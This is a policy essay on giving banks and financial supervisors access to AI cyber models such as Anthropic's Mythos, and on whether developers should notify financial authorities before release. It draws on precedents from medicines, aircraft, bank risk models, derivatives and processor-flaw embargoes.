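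Euro-area finance ministers pressed for access to Anthropic's Mythos model when they met on 4 May. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, wanted European companies to have such models so that they could protect themselves, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, had already argued that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Anthropic had by then briefed the European Commission on the model's abilities and risks, but the ministers still wanted access, and the EU was still negotiating over how its banks could test their systems, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026).

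Japan's three largest banks asked the US government for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. They met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on the request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) reported that the banks were expected to get access in late May. Only days later, The Next Web wrote that they already had it. The banks probably did get access, but they declined to comment and the date remains unclear.

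### How has access changed since?

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Ten days later it had to suspend access to its newest Mythos model under a US export control order, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports. When the government lifted the order, American organisations got the model back first.

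Access has since become much wider. In August Anthropic let companies on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs, but not for other tasks. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for direct access under published criteria. The current version costs about a third as much per word as the original, according to the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. British and German banks can therefore apply now, though there is no public count of how many have succeeded.

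### Was the small group justified?

There were good security reasons to limit access at first. A model that finds flaws for a bank can find the same flaws for a thief, and each new user adds a risk that access will leak. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos soon after its launch, and that FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, feared that immediate broad access could overwhelm banks' security teams. That fear was reasonable. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work.

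A small group can also protect outsiders when it finds flaws in software that others use. If JPMorgan finds a flaw in a file-transfer program and the maker fixes it, every bank that installs the fix benefits. Fixing a flaw in software JPMorgan wrote for itself benefits only JPMorgan and its customers.

Until May, a nondisclosure agreement also kept the partners' findings inside the programme. Anthropic then let partners warn regulators, other banks and the public, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret makes sense, but the agreement could have let partners warn regulators from the start.

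There is no public evidence that any bank won customers because it had Mythos. The head start from having Mythos also shrank as rival tools appeared. Retail Banker International reports that OpenAI offered its own hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, and that NatWest and Santander already had it. According to DIGIT, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the two models performed similarly in simulated tasks. GFMA (2026), a lobby group for banks and other capital-market firms, told the FSB that existing models can do much of this work and that firms waiting for the most advanced ones may fall behind.

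So the British banks were at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than their lack of access to Mythos suggests. The security argument explains why Anthropic chose a small group, but not why the first group contained no foreign bank.

### Is a briefing also marketing?

A briefing about a dangerous model can help sell it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. It argues that selective access lets developers make money from hacking tools while keeping them from criminals. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. A bank that rebuilt its security work around Mythos during the free period would have a reason to keep using it when it had to pay.

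But publicity about danger can also hurt a developer. The White House cited the risk of misuse when it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, so Anthropic could not sell the model to some customers who wanted it.

A supervisor can hold the briefing but reduce its marketing value by asking every developer the same questions, covering failures as well as abilities, and forbidding developers to mention the meeting in sales material. It should also invite competing developers. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who works for OpenAI, told the BBC that Bailey had not approached him directly, even though OpenAI had a comparable model.

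### What if the authority passes the information on?

Suppose Larkfield tells a supervisor that its next model, Heron 5, will go on sale on 12 January. A rival that finds out can launch its own model a day earlier, or offer banks a discount for signing a two-year contract before Christmas.

Customers can exploit information too. When the supervisor warns banks that Heron 4.1 blocks ordinary payments, a bank may use the warning to demand a lower price, and a rival's sales staff may hear of it from the bank. The supervisor still has to give the warning. It can limit the damage by telling banks only to go back to Heron 4.0 for payment screening, and by telling them promptly when Larkfield has fixed the fault.

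The authority may also leak information by accident through the technology it buys. If an official pastes Larkfield's notice into a competitor's chatbot to get a summary, the competitor's servers receive the notice. The same could happen if the authority stores its files with a cloud company that trains its own models. An authority should check which companies can access the system where it stores developers' reports.

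### Small developers and downloadable models

Reporting duties burden small developers more because much of the cost is fixed. Larkfield's sample notice lists a duty officer available day and night, and covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working normal hours. If reporting costs $500,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 million and 0.001% for one that earns $50 billion.

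But not every small developer should be exempt, because a start-up with 12 employees might supply the model that screens payments at 60 banks. It would be better to exempt developers whose models support no critical financial service, and to let the other small developers share an emergency desk with their cloud provider.

After a model's weights are released for download, the developer may have nobody who can brief a financial supervisor about it. The original team may have moved on, and outsiders may have altered the version a bank runs. If the model fails, the vendor or cloud company that runs it for the bank is a better source of information than the developer.

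Authorities can at least test such a model without the developer's permission, as the NIST centre did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such tests show what a model can do, but not how often it has failed at other banks.

### American developers and American recipients

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government can influence which foreign banks get their models. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain after the June export order. Access has been uneven even among public bodies in allied countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (AFP, 2026). That same week, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety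 testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first time Britain's AI Security Institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release.

The US has a legitimate interest in keeping hacking tools from hostile states, but it is less clear what the country gains when a large British bank has weaker defences than an American one. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, the stolen money was in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The hackers broke into the central bank in Dhaka and sent payment orders from there, so they did not need to break into the New York Fed.

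Restrictions also encourage other countries to look elsewhere for AI. Rees wants Britain to build relationships with AI companies in countries such as China and France. A British bank that followed this advice and also operated in New York might then have to explain its use of a Chinese AI model to the Federal Reserve, which is already asking banks about such technology.

Industry cooperation could also put foreign banks at a disadvantage. Anand and colleagues report that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon has urged corporate leaders to join a US-focused group on AI risks. If developers warn that group first, foreign banks will again learn of the risks later.

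### What may competitors tell each other?

Antitrust law limits what banks can say when they warn each other about AI, because they are competitors. In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks €225 million for sharing information about planned loan terms and lending volumes. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that such an exchange can be illegal even without proof that it harmed customers. A Portuguese court later ruled that the time limit for the case had passed.

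Technical warnings carry much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. So three banks can tell each other that Heron 4.1 blocks ordinary payments and that Heron 4.0 does not. They should not tell each other what they pay for Heron, or agree to boycott it until Larkfield cuts the price. They can jointly ask for a better model card if each bank still decides for itself whether to buy Heron.

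The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit the industry set up in 1999, works within these limits. Its members include thousands of financial firms in many countries, which exchange signs of attacks, attack methods and defences rather than prices or business plans. Members can report anonymously and mark their warnings with Traffic Light Protocol labels. FS-ISAC set up a separate forum for central banks and supervisors in 2018, and Google Cloud joined its programme for critical suppliers in 2023. A developer could therefore use FS-ISAC to reach many firms and authorities at once, but would need another way to reach banks that are not members.

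In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of such exchanges. Its antitrust exemption, one of the protections listed in Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, lets private companies share threat information and defensive measures for security purposes, but not prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The exemption will lapse with the rest of the act on 11 December unless Congress renews it again. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech. The Congressional Research Service has warned that private exchange of threat information may collapse without the act. That seems too pessimistic about antitrust, because most technical warnings would remain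 lawful. But a bank might wait for its lawyers to review a warning before sending it, and a day's delay matters during an attack.

AI developers compete with each other too. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. If Larkfield and a rival also agreed to delay their next models until spring, they might break antitrust law, even if they did it for safety. A supervisor should therefore ask each developer about its release dates separately and not pass the answers to the others.

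### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups. The argument is that a large developer can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one, so it gains when its warnings lead to more rules.

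Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply is good but incomplete, because the exemption covers duties such as publishing a safety framework, and smaller developers of frontier models must still report critical safety incidents.

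The charge is weak against a one-page quarterly notice that exempts developers who hardly matter to finance, though it would be much stronger against a rule requiring every developer to run a large safety department before selling to a bank.

Supervisors who learn about AI mainly from Anthropic may also come to see the dangers as Anthropic does and regard its security products as the natural solution. Anthropic may be right about both, but supervisors need other sources to check this, such as competing developers, banks' own security staff and a public testing institute.

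### Three remedies

Equal notice to all authorities is the easiest remedy and should come first. A developer would send the same short notice to every FSB member at the same time, leaving out anything it would not want a rival state to read. Claims Journal reports that officials at the FSB's April meeting worried about financial systems outside the United States. Equal notice would address part of that concern, but it would not give anyone access to the tool itself.

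GFMA's proposal for standard disclosures by AI providers would do something similar for banks with little bargaining power. If Larkfield sent every customer the same timely notice of important model changes, a small bank would learn of a change as soon as a global bank did.

Access by role would favour the organisations whose repairs protect the most other people, whether or not they are large customers. In finance, these include payment systems, clearing houses and makers of banking software. If one software company serves 300 small banks, a single repair there can protect all 300. Anthropic's June expansion was a step towards this, since it added many software vendors. But Anthropic also estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That measure favours large countries, because an attack on Sweden's payment system could hardly affect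 that many people, however much Swedes depend on it.

Published criteria make lobbying less useful. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Intended users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, including those at most operators of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams that simulate attacks | Two weeks, currently longer |
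| Specialized Access | Teams authorised to attack-test critical systems, such as those for transfers between banks | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

This is a clear improvement on April, but some advantages remain. Applicants still need a paid account. Glasswing's existing members move to the top level of access, while newcomers must go through an in-depth review. A Japanese payment system operator that wants the same access needs a review involving the US government.

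The programme also suits supervisors poorly because, by default, it covers only work on an organisation's own systems. The Dutch central bank could apply to test its own payment system, but not the systems of the banks it supervises. There is a separate approval for outside work, but it is meant for companies that serve customers.

Many small banks would benefit more from the model's results than from access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a software fix. A trusted institute could scan the programs that small banks have in common and send fixes to the companies that make them, without giving hundreds of banks a hacking tool.

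Someone other than the developer should also be able to review its decisions. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could hear appeals from a payment system or central bank that Anthropic had turned down. At present, a rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

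## How do other sectors inform a supervisor before release?

Makers of medicines and aircraft must show a regulator their evidence and get its permission before they sell a product. Banks in the EU need permission for major changes to their own risk models but only have to give notice of smaller ones. A US exchange can list a new derivative one business day after telling its regulator. A company that learns of a flaw in a computer chip usually doesn't have to tell any authority until someone exploits it.

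### Banks' own risk models

A European bank must hold capital in proportion to the risk of its loans. With its supervisor's permission, it can estimate that risk using its own statistical models. If the bank changes a model so that it estimates lower risk, the bank needs less capital, so supervisors want to hear about changes before they take effect.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts these changes by importance. The bank needs permission for a material change, must tell its supervisor about a lesser one at least two months before making it, and can report minor ones afterwards, at least once a year. A change's category depends partly on lists of types of change and partly on how far the change lowers the bank's risk-weighted exposures (its loans, adjusted for the risk of each).

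Suppose the Dutch bank has €40 billion of risk-weighted exposures, of which €8 billion are mortgages covered by one model. It revises that model, and the lists don't determine how the change should be treated.

- If the mortgage figure falls by 2%, or €160 million, the bank can report the change afterwards.
- If it falls by 6%, or €480 million, the bank must give two months' notice, because the fall is at least 5% of what the model covers.
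- If it falls by 8%, or €640 million, the bank needs permission, because that is 1.6% of the whole bank's total and the limit is 1.5%.

The bank also needs permission to reduce what the model covers by 15% or more, however small the model is. It may not split a material change into several smaller ones, and if in doubt it must choose the stricter treatment.

An application for permission includes technical documents and the findings of the bank's independent reviewers. A notice is shorter but still includes the reason for the change and its effect on exposures. During the two months, the supervisor can object that the bank has misjudged the importance of the change or that the new model breaks the capital rules. The supervisor's usual secrecy duties apply, and a leak couldn't disrupt a product launch because the bank doesn't sell the model.

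Some banks have ignored the limits. In 2020 Helaba, a public-sector bank based in Frankfurt, put off required updates to its model of possible trading losses and then changed the method without permission. The ECB fined it €6,825,000 and called the breach intentional (*Imposition of an administrative penalty on Landesbank Hessen-Thüringen Girozentrale*, 2023). Helaba said it had wrongly assumed that it didn't need approval. In March 2026 the ECB fined BofA Securities Europe €6.2 million for using its model on government bond options that it knew its permission did not cover (ECB, 2026).

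In both cases the formal offence was reporting inaccurate capital figures. The supervisor therefore has a second way to enforce the rule, because each quarter the bank must report a figure that depends on the model's output. Nothing comparable would reveal that an AI developer had not disclosed a change.

The more general problem has been that supervisors couldn't keep up with the number of material changes, according to the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). Banks had to wait to use better models and didn't know how long the wait would be. Supervisors also had less time to investigate their own concerns.

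After ten years of experience, the EBA wants fewer changes to need permission. A complete redesign would still need it, whatever its effect on capital. But a bank that added a risk factor to a model or improved the data would normally have to give only two months' notice, unless the change exceeded one of the numerical limits. This correction is sensible, and it is possible only because everyone agrees on what to measure.

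### New derivatives

A futures contract is a derivative, meaning its value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Until 2000, US exchanges needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list a new futures contract, and had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress then abolished both requirements, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) recounts. An exchange can still ask for approval, but it typically self-certifies the product instead, according to the CFTC's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024).

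Under eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification*, the CFTC must receive an exchange's filing by the opening of business on the business day before listing, so an exchange can file by the opening of business on Monday and start trading on Tuesday. The filing contains the contract's terms and an analysis of why it complies with the law. The exchange must post a copy on its website at the same time, though it can redact the parts it wants to keep confidential.

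The CFTC can ask for more information, but it can suspend the listing only while it pursues a case for false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners can't delegate the decision to suspend a listing to staff.

On Friday 1 December 2017, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and the CBOE Futures Exchange used this system to certify bitcoin futures, and a third exchange certified bitcoin options. In a statement that day, the CFTC's chairman, Christopher Giancarlo, called bitcoin "a commodity unlike any the Commission has dealt with in the past" (CFTC, 2017).

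In practice the CFTC had much longer than a day. CBOE had approached it in July, and its staff had discussed several drafts of the terms with the exchanges, according to a CFTC background paper (2018). The CFTC found no legal ground to stop the products, but it won concessions in the talks. Traders had to put down an initial deposit of 47% at CME and 44% at CBOE, more than ten times what CME required for corn. The exchanges also agreed to arrange access to data from the platforms where people trade bitcoin itself, and to coordinate their launches so that the CFTC could watch trading minute by minute.

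The firms that would bear the losses were less involved. Clearing members, mostly large banks and brokers, guarantee their customers' trades and pay into a common fund that covers defaults. A clearing member that refused to handle bitcoin could still lose money on it through the fund. In *Open letter to CFTC chairman Giancarlo regarding the listing of cryptocurrency derivatives*, Lukken (2017) complained on behalf of 64 of these firms that the one-day process had left no time to discuss deposits or a separate fund for bitcoin. Lukken also understood that some exchanges had not consulted their own risk committees.

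The CFTC answered that the law gave it no power to require a separate fund and did not provide for public comment. In January 2018, Giancarlo asked staff to consider making exchanges disclose what they had done to gather outside views, according to SIFMA's *CFTC MRAC Meeting* (2018). *Exchanges defend self-certification at CFTC meeting* reports that the exchanges pushed back. In *Opening Statement of Ed Pla* (2018), Pla, who also spoke for clearing members, wanted exchanges to include the industry's comments in their filings and say how they had dealt with them. But he conceded that proper consultation might have led to the same result.

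Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value over the following year, but no clearing member is known to have defaulted because of the futures. The launch was therefore a qualified success, but because of months of informal talks that the rule did not require. CBOE would still have complied if it had said nothing until 30 November.

Informal talks also depend on exchanges listing few products and cooperating with the regulator. The Congressional Research Service reports that exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts (bets on whether something will happen) a year between 2006 and 2020, but about 1,600 in 2025. The CFTC can't negotiate several drafts of each contract at that volume. In January 2025, the CFTC asked an exchange to suspend trading in two sports contracts while it reviewed them. The exchange refused, and the CFTC let the contracts stand.

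### New medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns about a new drug years before anyone can buy it. A company that wants to test a drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. During the trials, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects that the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within 7 if they were fatal or life-threatening. The FDA learns of individual incidents during testing this way, while AI developers can mostly choose whether to report incidents in their own testing.

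The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. It must submit full reports of its studies, whether or not they support its case, and the FDA normally gets data on individual patients so its statisticians can redo the analysis. For a completely new drug, the agency aims to decide about 12 months after the application arrives, or 8 months if the drug has priority.

Companies accept this much openness partly because the FDA protects their secrets. Federal law bars officials from revealing trade secrets, and the FDA normally won't confirm that an application exists if the company hasn't announced it. After approval, the agency publishes its reviewers' assessments with the trade secrets removed, so doctors and competitors can see why the drug was approved but not how to make it.

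The best-known success is the case of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe when William S. Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. At the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Kelsey also noticed a British medical journal's report of nerve damage and asked the company about it.

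In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it there. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. The United States had 17 known cases, so few largely because patients there got the drug only from samples given to doctors or from abroad.

Kelsey protected American patients without knowing about the birth defects, because she could see that the data was inadequate and could keep the drug off the market while she asked questions. In 1962 Congress strengthened this power. A company now needed the FDA's explicit approval and had to prove that its drug was effective as well as safe.

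A regulator with full access to the data can still miss a risk before release. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, after studies with about 5,400 people. Merck withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial confirmed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it. A study led by an FDA scientist, David Graham, used assumptions about how the drug was taken to estimate that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

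### Aircraft

An airliner also needs approval before it enters service. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a design when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed, performs properly and meets minimum standards. The agency can run any tests it considers necessary or require the manufacturer to run them. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, so the FAA had more than five years to examine the plane.

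Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed, and it relied on only one sensor at a time.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing limited what the FAA learned. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" would mean higher costs, more certification work and more pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to check designs on the FAA's behalf agreed to this, and the committee found no evidence that this employee told the agency.

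Boeing already had reason to worry about MCAS by then. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers about the test. The committee called this inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share the result.

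In 2016, during the review, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, up from 0.6. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not. People relying on an assessment of the original version had no reason to suspect it was out of date.

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is arguably worse than if Boeing had broken the rules, because better enforcement alone would not have fixed the problem.

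The FAA depended heavily on Boeing employees to check Boeing's work. In a 2016 company survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39% of respondents who represented the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure". Even after the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system on an airliner that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. Manufacturers can no longer leave out such a system because they consider it minor. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* also protects candour by barring the FAA from releasing safety information that companies submit voluntarily.

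Larkfield's sample notice has a similar weakness. If Larkfield had left out the gap in its testing and described the update only as "minor safety improvements", the entry would still have been true, but the Dutch supervisor would have learned nothing from it. A form with a field for common financial uses the developer has not tested would be harder to fill in misleadingly.

### Processor flaws and embargoes

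Security researchers who find a flaw in a product follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, keep the flaw secret for an agreed period (an embargo) while the maker prepares a fix, and then publish the details. Google's research team Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. No regulator runs this system, and secrecy depends on trust and sometimes on nondisclosure agreements.

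On 1 June 2017, Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about a new type of flaw in their processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces, from which another program can work out passwords and other secrets. The main variants, named Meltdown and Spectre, affected most computers then in use. On a shared machine in a data centre, one customer might have been able to read another's data.

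The repairs required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, so more and more companies had to be told, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and the press worked out much of the story, so the companies went public on 3 January.

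The embargo worked in one respect. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaws in an attack during those seven months, and the largest cloud companies had protected most of their systems by the time the flaws became public.

But nobody in the circle had told the US government. Intel later told Congress that it had not contacted the government's computer emergency team because it had seen no sign of attackers exploiting the flaws. Google said it had left the decision to the chip companies. Intel had, however, told some customers in China, reportedly including Lenovo. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, senators complained that the Chinese government had probably known about the flaws before the US government did.

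Intel's reason makes sense for an ordinary flaw, because each additional person who knows about it could leak it. It was much less convincing for flaws in most of the world's computers, because the government needed time to plan repairs to its own systems and advise everyone else. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes widely used security advice, learned of the flaws only when the public did. It first recommended replacing the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing the available updates, which cost much less.

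Smaller cloud companies and makers of less common operating systems also heard late or not at all, and had to start their repairs when attackers could already read the details. Even companies that had months to prepare made mistakes. Microsoft suspended an update that left some computers with AMD processors unable to start, and Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it caused unexpected restarts.

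A bank supervisor would probably have fared no better than the rest of the government. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties were due to start in September 2026, might not have changed this. It requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours if attackers are actively exploiting it, and nobody was known to be exploiting these flaws.

Since 2025 Project Zero has tried a compromise in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the product's name and the date the embargo ends, but no technical details. The date would help a supervisor prepare banks, though the name may also help attackers.

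Long embargoes have also become riskier. Three teams independently discovered Meltdown, and two discovered Spectre, within months of each other and without AI. If several companies now have models that can find such flaws, anyone who finds one should assume that somebody else will find it soon, which would make seven months of secrecy hard to defend.

### The five precedents compared

| Product | What the authority sees | Time before release | Who protects the information | What the authority may do | Documented result |
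|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banks' risk models | The change, its reason and its effect on capital; full technical documents if the change is material | Two months for a notice; until approval for a material change | The supervisor | Refuse a material change, or object to a notice | Helaba changed its model without permission; the ECB fined it |
| US derivatives | The contract's terms and the exchange's legal analysis | One business day | The exchange publishes the filing, but can request secrecy for parts | Ask questions; suspend the listing on narrow grounds | Months of informal talks brought safeguards for bitcoin futures |
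| US medicines | All trial results, usually with data on each patient | Years for the trials, then about 8 to 12 months | The FDA; it publishes its assessment after approval | Stop a trial or refuse approval | The FDA kept thalidomide off the market |
| US aircraft | Designs, tests and safety assessments, many checked by the maker's own employees | More than five years for the 737 MAX | The FAA and the manufacturer | Demand tests, refuse approval or ground the aircraft | The FAA misunderstood MCAS until after the first crash |
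| Processor flaws | Nothing, unless a company chooses to tell it | Seven months for the companies; none for the US government | The companies, by agreement | Advise the public | The embargo mostly held, but official advice started from nothing |

How the regulator handled the evidence mattered more than how long the review lasted. Kelsey stopped thalidomide under a rule that gave her 60 days at a time, because she examined the evidence herself and treated gaps in it as a reason to wait. The FAA had five years with the 737 MAX but missed the most important fact about it. It relied on a description from Boeing, which would have had to pay for more pilot training if the description had been fuller.

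The authority also needs a reason to expect an honest answer. An exchange will need the CFTC's goodwill for its next product, and a drug company can't get approval without submitting data. Intel did not depend on the government's computer emergency team in a similar way.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The first difficulty is that **AI has no agreed test of safety**. A drug trial can compare the number of heart attacks among people who took the drug and people who did not. A bank can calculate that its new model lowers risk-weighted exposures by 6%, and the supervisor can check the calculation. Nobody can say whether Heron's 7 break-ins in 20 attempts are above or below a safe level, because there is no agreed safe level. Larkfield also built the practice network. If a rule required developers to notify the supervisor whenever the success rate doubled, a developer could avoid doing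 so by making next year's network harder.

A common test would help, but it would need constant revision, because it stops distinguishing dangerous models from the rest once most models can pass it. Drug regulators don't face this problem, since the human heart doesn't become more vulnerable to damage each year.

**Many uses of an AI model are unknown at release.** Boeing knew that airlines would use the 737 MAX to carry passengers. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for conditions it was not approved for, but the patient still takes a known dose of a known substance. Larkfield, by contrast, may release Heron in January and learn in September that a vendor has built a payment agent on it, which a briefing in December could not have covered.

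This difficulty is smaller for attacks, because Heron's ability to break into software does not depend on which products vendors later build. A developer can test that ability and report it before release. Pre-release disclosure is therefore better suited to warning about misuse than to predicting that an agent will block ordinary payments.

AI developers also **update their products far more often** than drug or aircraft makers. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, and an aircraft maker may sell one design for decades. Suppose eight AI developers each make ten significant changes to their models a year. If every change needed two months' notice, a supervisor would receive 80 notices a year and have about 13 waiting periods running at any time. European supervisors struggled with changes to banks' risk models even though they had known how to assess them for years.

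Waiting can also do harm. If Larkfield discovers that criminals can easily get Heron to write convincing fake bank letters, it should repair the safeguards that day. Exempting such repairs from notice would be reasonable, but the exemption could also have covered the update that blocked 120,000 customers' payments, since that update changed the safeguards too. A rule that covered only new models would also have missed that update. The EU's ban on splitting a material change into smaller ones is worth copying, though a supervisor would need to be able to measure the combined effect of small updates to a model.

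Finally, **a financial authority does not license the model**. Merrell had to answer the FDA's questions before it could sell thalidomide. If the Dutch central bank learns that Heron 5 can break into payment software, the bank can't delay the launch, and Larkfield can decline to answer its questions. Some governments already test models before release by agreement with the developers, but the testers are not financial authorities.

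The CFTC's position in 2017 was closer to the Dutch central bank's, since it had almost no power to stop the bitcoin futures. But it regulated the exchanges and could ask for a larger deposit from traders. No equivalent setting on an AI model would make it safe for every bank. The Dutch central bank has power over the banks, so it would have to use the time before release to get them ready, much as the cloud companies prepared before Meltdown became public.

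How much notice an authority needs depends on whether it can delay the release. A regulator that decides whether to approve a product needs time to study the evidence, and it can make the company wait if it needs more. An authority that can only prepare banks needs to hear early enough for the slowest important bank to act. If that bank takes three weeks to install an urgent update across its payment systems, a single paragraph a month before the launch would help it more than a detailed briefing the day before.

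## Should financial authorities be told before a model is released?

Financial authorities should be told before a model is released, mainly so that they can prepare banks. A month's notice is enough for that, but not for banks to repair all the software a powerful new model might attack. The US government already sees some models early, and the US Treasury helped design the arrangement. There is no public sign that any central bank or bank supervisor regularly receives the test results.

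### Who sees a model early today?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

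The government's 30 days therefore come before the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before it goes on sale. If the partners then have it to themselves for another 30 days, the government will have had 60 days to prepare by the time the model goes on sale, a bank among the trusted partners will have had 30, and every other bank may have had none.

An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days of access, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

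The order gave one financial authority, the Treasury, a clear role in designing the voluntary framework, together with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. But it does not require the NSA director to consult the Treasury about which models to cover, and it does not mention the Federal Reserve or any other bank regulator. It provides for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

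The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The public therefore cannot tell whether the Treasury sees the test results or passes them to the Fed. The Fed was still asking for access to Mythos in mid-July, which suggests that it was not regularly receiving such information then.

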